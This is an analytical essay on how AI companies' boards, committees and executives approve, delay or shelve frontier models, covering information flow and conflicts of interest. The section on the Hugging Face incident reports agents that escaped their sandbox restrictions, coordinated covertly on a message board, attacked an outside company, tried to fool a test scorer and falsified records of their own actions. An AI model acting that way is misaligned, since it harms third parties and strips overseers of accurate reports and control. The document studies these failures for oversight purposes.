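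Neither evaluation measures one of the Preparedness Framework's capability thresholds. The decision also required a judgement about usefulness. Jain told journalists there was a trade-off, because a model trained too hard to stay within its task may give up as soon as it meets an obstacle (Kobie). A company that wanted to launch could easily have described the model's faults as a necessary result of making it persistent.

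This is the clearest case of a company giving up something valuable. The announcement came the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson expected some people to dismiss the decision as a publicity stunt, but pointed out that it would be a poor one because investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

Two facts make the case less impressive. OpenAI was in the middle of a series of embarrassing incidents involving its AI agents, so another badly behaved model could have done it unusual harm. It also gave up only one version, since it planned to keep building on the same base model, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

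It is also unclear who decided. Jain explained the decision, but the coverage attributes it only to OpenAI. The SAG may have recommended against the release, the SSC may have threatened to block it, or Altman may have agreed with Jain before either body had to act. Each possibility would support a different view of who should certify models. Given the public evidence, the case provisionally belongs with management's decisions.

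### Approvals that critics dispute

The earliest complaint concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. In July, *The Washington Post* reported that safety staff had felt pressured to finish a new set of tests in about a week to meet a launch date OpenAI had already chosen. One employee said the company had planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to launch. OpenAI said it "didn't cut corners" on its safety process but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff.

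The two accounts are compatible, since a tired team can complete every required test. OpenAI later rated GPT-4o at Medium overall, a level at which its framework allowed release. So the complaint is mainly that the company set the release date before the testing. Staff who need longer must then ask the company to delay a date it has already promised, as they would in the two-week case. What happened earlier with GPT-4 in India was worse, because Microsoft tested the model on the public without the joint safety board's approval.

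In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework therefore required safeguards against misaligned behaviour, and that OpenAI had violated California's AI safety law by releasing the model without them. OpenAI told Fortune that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant the safeguards to apply only if a model could also work by itself for long periods. Its tests and its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had found that GPT-5.3-Codex could not.

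OpenAI may well have intended this reading from the start. But Axios had reported in December 2025 that the company was already planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity, so it had about two months to correct the wording before the release. It clarified the rule only after the rule had become inconvenient. The SAG's reading allowed the launch to go ahead, which also shows the limits of having an internal group interpret a company's policy. Not For Private Gain lists the episode among its reasons for doubting that OpenAI follows the framework consistently.

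Anthropic made a similar judgement that month when it placed Claude Opus 4.6 below its threshold for automating AI research, on evidence it admitted was partly subjective. The evidence included a survey of 16 of its own staff, none of whom thought the model could be made to replace a junior researcher within three months. The sample was small, and although the respondents knew the model well, they worked for the company that wanted to sell it.

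Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to make a full case identifying the risks from a misaligned model and explaining how it had reduced them. In response to the doubts, Anthropic did part of this work anyway. When it launched the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, it had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 on 10 February. The subjective finding matters less as a result, because readers could examine much of the argument that a crossing would have required. Treating the threshold as crossed would have been more cautious, as Anthropic had done with Opus 4 when it could not rule out the danger from weapons.

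The remaining complaint is that OpenAI rated Astra as Critical before its framework specified safeguards for that level, though Not For Private Gain credits the company with noticing the gap and promising an update. OpenAI's best reply is in its post of 1 September, which said the safeguards had to stop attackers from using Astra against well-defended systems, and to detect and contain harmful actions that the model took by itself. These aims are sensible, but OpenAI published them only when it announced that Astra had met them.

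### Why counting refusals proves little

Adding up these cases doesn't show whether the companies are careful or careless, because nobody outside them knows how many models they should have refused to train or release.

The number of releases a company has refused doesn't show the public how many unsafe ones it approved. If a company refuses four of 40 releases, those four may be the only unsafe ones, or there may be 12 others that it approved. A company that has never refused a release is just as hard to judge, because it may approve whatever it is shown, or its engineers may fix every problem before they ask for approval.

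The fact that a company has refused a model at least once is weak evidence that it is careful. Suppose a careful company refuses 90% of the unsafe models it considers, and a careless one refuses 30%. If each considers ten unsafe models and decides on each independently, the careful company is almost certain to refuse at least one, and the careless company has about a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of doing so. On average the careful company would refuse nine and the careless one three, so the number of refusals would help to tell them apart, but only for someone who knew that there had been ten unsafe models.

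The absence of a catastrophe does not show how many models companies have wrongly approved, because a model can be too dangerous to release and still be unlikely to cause one. If a company wrongly approves ten models, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, there is still about a 90% chance that none occurs.

The known cases are also a biased sample. Companies have reasons to announce refusals that make them look responsible, while disputed approvals come to light when an employee talks to a reporter or a watchdog reads a system card closely. Kolter's two delays became public only because Musk sued. There may be many more delays and doubtful approvals that haven't become public.

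A record like this can still disprove claims that something always or never happens. Anthropic's treatment of Mythos and OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra contradict the claim that companies always give in to commercial pressure, and Kolter's testimony contradicts the claim that a board committee can't delay a model without a crisis. None of these cases shows how often a company or committee would make the right decision. To estimate that, someone would have to re-examine a sample of the models that the companies approved, as the AI Security Institute re-examined Astra.

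### Who made each decision

The table groups the decisions by who made them, so far as that is known.

| Date | Model | Decision | Who decided | Known cost of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Management** | | | | |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | Released after hurried tests, by staff accounts | OpenAI leadership | None |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Released with ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution | Anthropic's chief executive and RSO | Computing power; some harmless requests refused |
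| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Released, treated as High in biology | OpenAI leadership, advised by the SAG | Extra safeguards |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Released without safeguards that critics thought compulsory | OpenAI leadership, advised by the SAG | None |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Judged below the research threshold | Anthropic's chief executive and RSO | A published sabotage report |
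| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Limited to selected organisations | Anthropic's management | About two months of general sales |
| July–August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and others | Some training and testing paused | OpenAI; individuals not named | Research delays; no figure published |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Released, with hacking abilities restricted | OpenAI leadership, advised by the SAG | Monitoring; interrupted work for users |
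| September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | Apparently OpenAI's management | A planned launch; some customers |
| **A body independent of management** | | | | |
| Before May 2026 | Two unnamed models | Delayed | OpenAI's SSC | Unknown |

Only one decision in the table was made by people outside management, and it has the fewest details. No comparable refusal by Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust or Alphabet's board is publicly known. Almost all the restraint that outsiders can examine has come from executives, who could also end it when they chose. Anthropic put a model of the same class as Mythos on general sale after two months, and OpenAI replaced the shelved version of Astra in about the same time.

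## What the deciding bodies are told

Even a strong veto is no use against a danger that the governance body never hears about. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) apparently delayed two models before May 2026, but it could do so only because someone had told it that the models were nearly ready. OpenAI's earlier board could have dismissed the chief executive over the launch of ChatGPT, but it had no chance to delay the launch because the directors learned of it on Twitter.

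A warning usually passes through several people before it reaches a board. An engineer notices something, a colleague on call judges how serious it is, a manager decides whether executives need to know, and the executives decide whether to tell the directors. If each of the four passes on 80% of serious warnings, the directors will hear about only 41% of them (0.8⁴), even though nobody is hiding anything. They will hear about even fewer if one of the four holds back warnings to avoid delaying a launch.

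### Briefings, reports and complaints

OpenAI has promised to brief the SSC on the safety tests of major models, and the committee can demand any other information. This arrangement works for releases, because a launch date prompts the briefing. If something goes wrong between releases, the committee may have to know about it before it can ask for information.

What Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is told depends less on when models are released. The trustees can request information from the company, and they receive its Risk Reports and the internal criticism of those reports. Since April 2026 they have also had a right to regular briefings. Anthropic described that change as formalising a requirement, which suggests that it had already briefed them in some way.

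Anthropic also shares unredacted Risk Reports with its staff, so people who work on the models every day can notice if a report leaves out something the trustees ought to know. Staff can report suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy anonymously. In March 2026 Anthropic published a revised reporting policy that added channels and let employees ask informally whether something might be a breach, which may be easier for an unsure employee than making an accusation.

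But a system for reporting breaches works best when a colleague has broken a rule. The OpenAI employees who saw AI agents misbehaving in May 2026 might not have thought anyone had committed a breach, because they were watching software do something unexpected.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It ran many copies of each model as agents. The agents worked on separate tasks and were not supposed to communicate with each other or reach the open internet, but they did both and then attacked Hugging Face. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release drove most of the attack.

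OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the longer technical report published with it on 26 August.

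| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI has not described any response |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to a hacking test whose agents were using a message board and probing the internal network | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | After an internal service crashed, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | Took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and began repairs |
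| 7 July | The rebuilt service was running | Resumed the hacking tests |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced an attack the day before | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems | Began an investigation and started stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Evidence linked OpenAI's own models to the attack | Told Hugging Face |
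| 21 July | | Told the public |

The agents got back onto the internet on 8 July, a day after the tests resumed, and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) shows that the company had already reported the attack to law enforcement when OpenAI realised it was responsible. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) puts the delay at a week. OpenAI had software that could read its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but was not running it on these tests.

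### Who understood what, and when

According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the incident on 5 July did not know that the message board existed or why the agents' messages mattered. Yet a team had seen an agent using such a message board in May, and responders had identified one on 27 June. The information therefore failed to reach the company's own response leaders before anyone had to decide whether to pass it to a committee of the board of directors.

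That failure only partly explains why the tests resumed. After finding that someone had seized control of an internal service, the responders of 5 July revoked the agents' credentials, so they evidently suspected the agents. They had reason enough to keep the tests off for longer, even without knowing about the message board. OpenAI conceded in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and wrote in the summary it published the same day that they "should have". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) took the harsher view that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

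OpenAI has not published the date on which Sam Altman or any other executive first heard about the agents' behaviour. Its teams reported regularly to executives from around 20 July, once they understood the scale of the incident, but the executives still did not get a complete picture. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work that used the research model and closely related models. They later found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July.

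It is not publicly known whether anyone told the SSC about the earlier signs. The committee might have asked about such signs unprompted, because the danger was no surprise. Toner (2026) called it an open secret among AI developers that they had long expected an incident like this. Not For Private Gain quotes an OpenAI employee as admitting that "related incidents have been happening for a while". If the committee had asked for a list of every time an agent escaped its restrictions, and the request had reached the right team, it could have learned of the May sightings.

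Slightly more is known about the period after the incident. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that it was carrying out its review "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee", and a spokesperson repeated this to Fortune (2026) three days later. At the end of the technical report, OpenAI states that the investigation and repairs went through its "established safety governance processes", then describes the general duties of the committee and the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). It does not explain there whether the committee questioned any staff, disagreed with management or ordered a change. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article that draws on TechCrunch, reports that in September the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, had still not commented publicly on the recent incidents.

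METR and Redwood could not settle the question either. OpenAI limited their work to the period from 26 June to 13 July and excluded its own investigation and its plans for repair, so they studied what the agents did and why, but not how managers had handled the warnings.

METR and Redwood's findings show why management's account may not be enough for a committee. OpenAI's technical report presents the attack mainly as an attempt to steal answers to the test. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it into accepting them. OpenAI's shorter summary is closer to their account. The difference matters to anyone judging whether similar models are safe, because a model is harder to test if it tries to hide its cheating.

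The agents also tried to falsify records of their own actions. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR and Redwood evaluated, they succeeded in places, always on a small scale. An executive could therefore unknowingly give directors a false account.

### Part-time directors and trustees

Checking such an account can take a lot of work. For the outside investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. Even so, they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they described as often unreliable.

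The SSC's members are all part-time directors. When OpenAI made the committee independent in September 2024, The Decoder listed them as Kolter, Adam D'Angelo, retired general Paul Nakasone, and Sony's former top lawyer Nicole Seligman. Kolter told the Associated Press, in an interview carried by Fortune (2025), that the committee's remit covers "the entire swath of safety and security issues", from weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that harm users' mental health.

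OpenAI's nonprofit has hired people to give away money and run its operations, but Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone there oversees the company full-time. As of early September 2026, the nonprofit had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the for-profit company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have meant to play down the committee's role.

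OpenAI must lend the nonprofit the staff it reasonably needs, so the SSC may have help that the company has not disclosed. But those employees would be checking their own managers' work. The committee would be more independent if it could hire its own investigators and choose which company staff to interview.

Paul Christiano announced on 9 September that he was joining the SSC and the board of OpenAI's nonprofit (Christiano 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*). While working at OpenAI, he helped develop a standard method of training AI models from human feedback, and he later founded a research centre that studies whether models might threaten their makers. This background makes him much better placed than most directors to notice a gap in a technical briefing. His statement mentions no other board, so the appointment may also fulfil OpenAI's promise to name a second director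 who sits only on the nonprofit's board.

Less is known about the LTBT's resources. The trust agreement might entitle the trustees to staff or money, but it was still unpublished in October. Their best-documented resource is the power to require an outside review of a Risk Report, which gives them access to technical expertise they lack. Such a review would help if the report had described a danger badly, but it might not help if nobody had told the trustees about an incident.

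### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI has concentrated on getting warnings to staff who can act on them. It is expanding its plan for safety incidents to include a procedure for misbehaving models. The procedure will define which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. This addresses the failures of May and June fairly directly, since an agent's attempts to get around its restrictions or coordinate with other agents would be grounds for escalation.

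OpenAI's new monitors now page security and research staff at any hour for the most serious alerts, and the company is building tools to end a test automatically if nobody answers. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), by November the company was monitoring most uses of its models, including all internal uses that involve tools.

OpenAI calculated that its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI had used its investigation to make the monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour, so they may do less well at spotting new kinds.

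None of the changes it listed in August requires anyone to notify the SSC. The committee may have an understanding with management about this, but under the written rules, a model could trigger the most serious kind of alarm, staff could stop the run and later restart it, and the directors might hear about any of this only if an executive chose to tell them.

### Employees as a source of warnings

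Directors who don't want to depend on executives for information can talk to staff directly, but OpenAI's treatment of three employees may have made staff less willing to talk.

Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI dismissed three safety staff around the start of October. Two, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager. OpenAI accused them of mishandling sensitive information and told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It did not connect the dismissals with METR or the incident. Korbak says a manager told him in person that he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR.

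Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the SSC, the SAG and another advisory council. In it, they denied leaking information to the press or going beyond their jobs in dealing with outsiders. They warned that the dismissals had left former colleagues "afraid to speak", and asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

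Outsiders cannot judge the accusations because OpenAI has not published its evidence. Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss the employees, the dismissals could make others afraid to talk, because people who don't know what their colleagues did wrong can't tell which conversations are still safe. Publishing clear rules would reduce that fear without requiring OpenAI to disclose details of the three cases.

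According to the letter, Balesni had been talking to board members about his work on keeping models' reasoning readable, so at least some directors were already in direct contact with a safety researcher. But by the time all three wrote to the SSC together, they had lost access to the company's evidence.

Executives' responsibilities also affect which warnings reach the board. In July, Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that an executive in charge of both research and safety teams would replace the departing head of safety. Such an executive can stop a research project quickly, without having to persuade a rival department. But if one of their own projects became dangerous, the same executive would have to admit it to the board.

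### Is a review before release too late?

The model that drove the attack on Hugging Face was never meant for customers, so a committee that reviewed only releases would not have considered it. The Preparedness Framework covers some agents that OpenAI's staff use internally, but only if they are substantially more capable than earlier systems. OpenAI described the model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so the framework might not have covered it.

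A committee that reviewed a model before its training run would have to rely on forecasts, because there would be no model to test yet. It also could not approve everything. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July hacking experiments alone. A part-time body would have to limit itself to a few decisions, such as whether to begin the largest training runs or restart work after a serious breach, and leave the rest to staff and monitors.

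The restart on 7 July was a decision of that kind. But if OpenAI had needed the SSC's approval, the leaders handling the incident would have told the committee that staff had rebuilt the service and closed the known way in, and the committee might well have agreed. To make a better decision, its members would have had to ask the research teams whether anyone had seen the agents do something similar before. An earlier review would therefore have helped only if the committee also had a better source of information.

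A review before release is still useful because release gives outsiders the chance to misuse a model. It helps much less with Christiano's main worry, that AI systems will soon automate AI research inside the companies and improve faster than anyone can control. He put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at about 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, but called these numbers subjective.

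A company could use a powerful model only internally, but then there would be no release, which is what usually brings a model before a committee. Anthropic's trustees should still hear about such a model because their briefings cover training, although they could stop its use only through the board. At OpenAI, the SSC's agreements specifically mention a power to halt releases, which would not apply to a model used only internally.

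## Conflicts of interest of the people who decide

Even a well-informed committee may approve a model it should refuse if its members gain from the release. Members may own shares in the company, owe their position to the chief executive, sit on two boards at once, or run a business that buys the company's models. These interests matter most when the evidence is unclear, as in the two-week case, because people can then sincerely believe the interpretation that suits them.

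### Shares

Dario Amodei, who approves Anthropic's models together with the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), owns about 2% of the company. That is one of the smallest stakes any founder and chief executive has held when their company went public in recent decades, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Jared Kaplan, the RSO, is also a co-founder, and Fried and Reiter estimate that he holds a similar stake.

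If Anthropic is worth $1 trillion and each founder owns 2%, each founder's stake is worth $20 billion. A delay that lowered the share price by 5% would cost each of them about $1 billion on paper. An RSO who is a co-founder therefore has the same financial interest as the chief executive whose judgement he is supposed to check.

ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) reports that Anthropic's founders have committed to giving away 80% of their wealth. Each would still keep about $4 billion of a $20 billion stake. The pledge may also make a high share price seem more worthwhile to them, because a higher price would fund larger gifts.

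OpenAI's nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, has a large financial stake in the company. Not For Private Gain values the Foundation's shares at close to $200 billion, so a 5% fall would cost it almost $10 billion. In March 2026, the Foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. Members of its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) could reason that a successful launch would pay for medical research and so serve humanity. The directors of OpenAI's for-profit company are not allowed to consider stockholders' financial interests when they decide on safety. Because the Foundation is a stockholder, this rule should prevent them from using that argument, but it is less clear that the rule binds the committee.

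The senior Google staff who approve Gemini models probably hold Alphabet shares, but the share price depends less on any one model because advertising brings in most of Alphabet's revenue. Google also owns part of Anthropic, so if a delay to Gemini sent customers to Claude, Google would recover a little of what it lost.

### Advisers who depend on the people they advise

Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) could have a conflict of interest even if they owned no shares. The chief executive or his delegate controls their appointments, so a member who wants to stay has a reason not to recommend delay too often. The chief executive can also choose people who already tend to agree with him. This influence would be hard to detect because those members would feel no pressure.

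Trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) are less dependent on management. Existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic" (Anthropic, 2026). But a trustee may want to work for the company. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, joined the trust in January 2026 and left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

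There is no public evidence that the prospect of a job affected anything Cuéllar did as a trustee. But trustees who know that Anthropic might later hire them have a reason to stay on good terms with its executives. Anthropic could remove that reason by refusing to hire trustees for a few years after they leave.

### Directors who sit on both of OpenAI's boards

When Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, nine of its ten existing directors also sat on the for-profit company's board.

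A director on both boards should have little trouble reconciling the two roles when a decision clearly concerns safety, because both roles require attention to the mission. It is harder to tell which decisions concern safety, and OpenAI has not publicly defined them. A launch date, a monitoring budget or a contract with a large customer can look like an ordinary business matter, and company directors may consider profit when deciding such matters.

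The overlap also means that most Foundation directors would be judging their own work if they reviewed the company's safety oversight. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to disclose how directors have handled these conflicts and whether the nonprofit's board has its own lawyers. Separate lawyers could at least advise the nonprofit without also working for the company.

### Customers, suppliers and other outside interests

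Not For Private Gain identifies commercial ties to OpenAI or its market for six of the ten Foundation directors:

| Director | Outside interest |
|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Investments in OpenAI's partners and suppliers, including Helion Energy and Retro Biosciences |
| Bret Taylor | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models |
| Adam D'Angelo | Runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer |
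| Adebayo Ogunlesi | His firm, Global Infrastructure Partners, is a partner in a $30 billion AI data-centre fund |
| David Vélez | Runs Nubank, an OpenAI customer |
| Robin Vince | Runs the bank BNY, an OpenAI customer |

D'Angelo's tie is especially relevant because OpenAI named him to the SSC when it made the committee independent in 2024. If he is still a member, he helps decide whether OpenAI must delay its models, and his company sells access to those models.

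But a customer does not always want a quick release. A bank could benefit from giving its staff a better model but suffer if criminals used that model to attack it. D'Angelo was also running Quora when he voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023, and Ilya Sutskever voted the same way while holding OpenAI shares. A financial interest is therefore a poor guide to how one director will vote, though it may still affect a board's decisions over many years.

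Jay Kreps left Anthropic's board in May 2026. loops presumes that he had a conflict of interest but does not identify one, so his departure is not good evidence that Anthropic enforces its rules on conflicts.

Trustees without shares can have outside interests too. Christopher Stubbs joined the LTBT in October 2026, less than three weeks after Harvard announced that he was stepping down as an adviser on AI. As an adviser, he had helped Harvard's largest faculty get access to models including Claude, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026). He remained on a faculty committee on AI. He does not appear to gain personally from Harvard's use of Claude, and this tie is much weaker than that of a director whose own company is a customer.

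### Who can enforce the protections

Anthropic and OpenAI both have rules intended to limit these conflicts. Anthropic's trustees hold no equity, as Anthropic (2026) confirmed when it announced Ben Bernanke's appointment. OpenAI's rules come mostly from its agreements with the attorneys general.

| Protection | Who could enforce it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| LTBT trustees own no Anthropic shares | Probably the trustees, Anthropic, the founders' company or very large shareholders | Most of these enforcers are insiders |
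| SSC's chair sits only on the nonprofit's board | Attorneys general | Does not cover the committee's other members |
| OpenAI's company directors consider only the mission on safety | Attorneys general | A director's real motive is hard to prove |
| Directors on both boards take yearly training in their duties | Attorneys general | Training leaves the conflict in place |
| OpenAI has a conflict-of-interest policy | Attorneys general can insist that it has one; the board applies it | OpenAI has not disclosed its details |

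The entry for the LTBT depends on the trust agreement, which Anthropic published with its registration statement on 26 October. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) explains that outside shareholders can enforce the agreement only if they have held at least 10% of certain voting shares for a year and keep them throughout the lawsuit. Few investors could afford that much of a company worth $1 trillion, and Amazon and Google hold mainly non-voting stock. The voting trustees, Anthropic and the company through which the founders vote can also enforce the agreement. If they all agreed to ignore a breach, an ordinary shareholder could do nothing under the agreement.

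The attorneys general are better enforcers because they do not work for OpenAI or own it. They could easily check whether Kolter had joined the company's board or whether directors had attended their training, but it would be much harder to show that a director who voted for a release was thinking about the share price.

OpenAI's agreements also require a majority of the company's directors to be independent, but they let the board decide whether an outside tie compromises a director's independence. Altman is the only manager on the board, so OpenAI can meet the requirement if it treats directors who run companies that are its customers as independent.

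Recusal, in which someone with a conflict stays out of a decision, works best for a contract between the company and a director's own business, and does little about directors' shareholdings. Under Delaware's law on public benefit corporations, owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest when the board balances profit against the company's public purpose. Company law generally treats a director's shares as a reason to look after the other shareholders. The founders of Anthropic could therefore comply with an ordinary recusal policy and still decide on releases that affect their own wealth.

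Alphabet's directors have a duty of loyalty too, but its shareholders would normally enforce it, and they would be more likely to complain about lost profit than about a dangerous release.

### What a share offering changes

Anthropic's sale of shares in November 2026 gave its founders and employees a public market price for their stakes, so they can now see immediately how investors react to a delay. The sale also required the company to describe its risks, which it did in 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Anthropic warned that its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and listed Dario Amodei's reputation as a risk to the business (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

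These disclosures may make it easier to hold back a model. Sharma notes that Anthropic told investors its safety assessments might lead it to delay, restrict or withhold a model. Shareholders who bought after reading that would struggle to argue that a delay had deceived them. If Anthropic's filing had described a safety process the company did not follow, they might be able to sue for their losses, but too late to stop a release.

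The filing also shows a conflict of interest in one of Anthropic's most important judgements. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to improve its AI, and the company claims it will lose to rivals if it fails to do so. Yet automating AI research is also one of the thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, so the chief executive and the RSO must judge whether a model is dangerously good at something the company has told investors it needs. Mowshowitz also thinks the filing plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

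Investors cannot outvote the founders, but they can make a delay expensive. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that contracts filed with the offering let Google tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Anthropic blacked out the targets, so outsiders cannot tell whether postponing one launch would put the money at risk. By Mowshowitz's count, the company has also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power.

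Anthropic could nevertheless afford the six-week delay in the two-week case. Mowshowitz puts its third-quarter 2026 revenue at $16.8 billion and its money on hand at $131 billion. Even if it earned nothing for six weeks, it would lose less than $8 billion, or about 6% of its money on hand. A delay to one model would cost far less because customers would keep paying for the existing ones. Sharma recommends that boards ask for this kind of calculation for a 90-day delay before they approve a launch. Directors would then know whether a safety delay threatened the company or only its quarterly results.

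The Nasdaq exemption that KSL reported, which let Anthropic put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee, probably matters less. It makes it easier for a manager to influence who becomes a director, even though Anthropic qualifies for it because of the LTBT, a trust that exists partly to check management. But the trust still elects its own directors, and the founders' votes already decide the other seats.

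OpenAI has apparently put off its own IPO until 2027, according to *Anthropic Is Pressing on With Thursday IPO, Despite a Spooked Market* (Barmann, 2026). Fried told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify their agreement if the company's structure made it hard to sell shares at a reasonable valuation. The IPO could therefore weaken OpenAI's protections before the public owned any shares. The attorneys general could refuse, which is an advantage of having outsiders enforce the rules.

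### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees do some of its certification work. Boeing engineers checked and approved parts of the 737 MAX's design on the agency's behalf. The aircraft's new software, MCAS, could push its nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. MCAS contributed to crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 that killed 346 people.

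Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published the final report of their investigation into the Boeing 737 MAX in September 2020. They had obtained an internal Boeing survey from November 2016, when the MAX was being certified. Among the Boeing employees who represented the FAA and answered the survey, 39% perceived potential undue pressure and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it.

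Boeing had a strong commercial reason to avoid extra pilot training. It had agreed to give Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the airline's pilots needed to train in a simulator. In 2013, Boeing staff discussed the risk that calling MCAS a new function would lead to more certification work and training. They decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system, and one of the FAA's representatives at Boeing agreed.

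The investigators also found that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and considered the result catastrophic. Some of the FAA's representatives at Boeing knew about the test, but the investigators found no evidence that anyone told the FAA.

The survey does not prove that pressure caused anyone to approve an unsafe design, since most respondents reported no pressure and the rest may have resisted it. The decisions about MCAS are stronger evidence, because representatives failed to pass on information that the FAA needed, or helped to obscure it. Boeing paid these representatives and controlled their careers, but they did not have founders' fortunes at stake, so the case is most relevant to the SAG and to the staff who write safety reports for executives.

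Congress tightened the system in December 2020 and gave the FAA a say in which employees could represent it. In 2024, an expert panel ordered by Congress reported that Boeing had reduced managers' opportunities to interfere with these employees. But it found that, despite a rule against pressuring them, managers could still retaliate through their pay and through the rankings that determine whom Boeing lays off first.

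### Where the comparison fails

Boeing's engineers were acting for a public regulator, had legal standards to apply, and could, at least in principle, take a concern to the FAA. Members of the SAG advise the executive who appointed them, so they are less protected in this respect than the engineers were.

Aviation also had agreed testing methods and decades of experience with crashes. Investigators could compare the pilot's ten seconds with the four seconds that the FAA's guidance assumed. No similar standard exists for much of what AI companies judge, such as whether a model could replace a research scientist. Outsiders will therefore find it harder to tell whether self-interest influenced an AI executive's convenient judgement.

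At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve models. Both are at the top of the company, and their main conflict of interest is their own ownership stake in it, so a survey about pressure from managers would reveal little about them.

The MAX disaster shows that delegated certification can fail badly, but not that it usually does. Manufacturers' employees helped certify aircraft for decades while flying became much safer. A fair test of the effect of conflicts of interest would compare many decisions by people who have them with similar decisions by people who don't, and nobody has such a comparison for frontier AI.

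### Founders would lose from a disaster too

Defenders of company control can reply that Anthropic's founders have more to lose than almost anyone, because a catastrophe caused by Claude could make their shares worthless and ruin their reputations. Executives with much at stake have also held models back, as those at Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview and those at OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

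The reply is right that founders have a financial reason to avoid a disaster, but that reason may be too weak. Suppose that waiting would remove the danger but cost a founder 5% of a $20 billion stake, while a disaster would destroy the whole stake. A founder who cared only about the money would release the model whenever the chance of disaster was below 5%. That threshold would be the same whether the disaster killed a hundred people or a million, because the founder cannot lose more than the whole stake. The promise to give away 80% does not change the threshold, since it reduces both possible losses by the same proportion.

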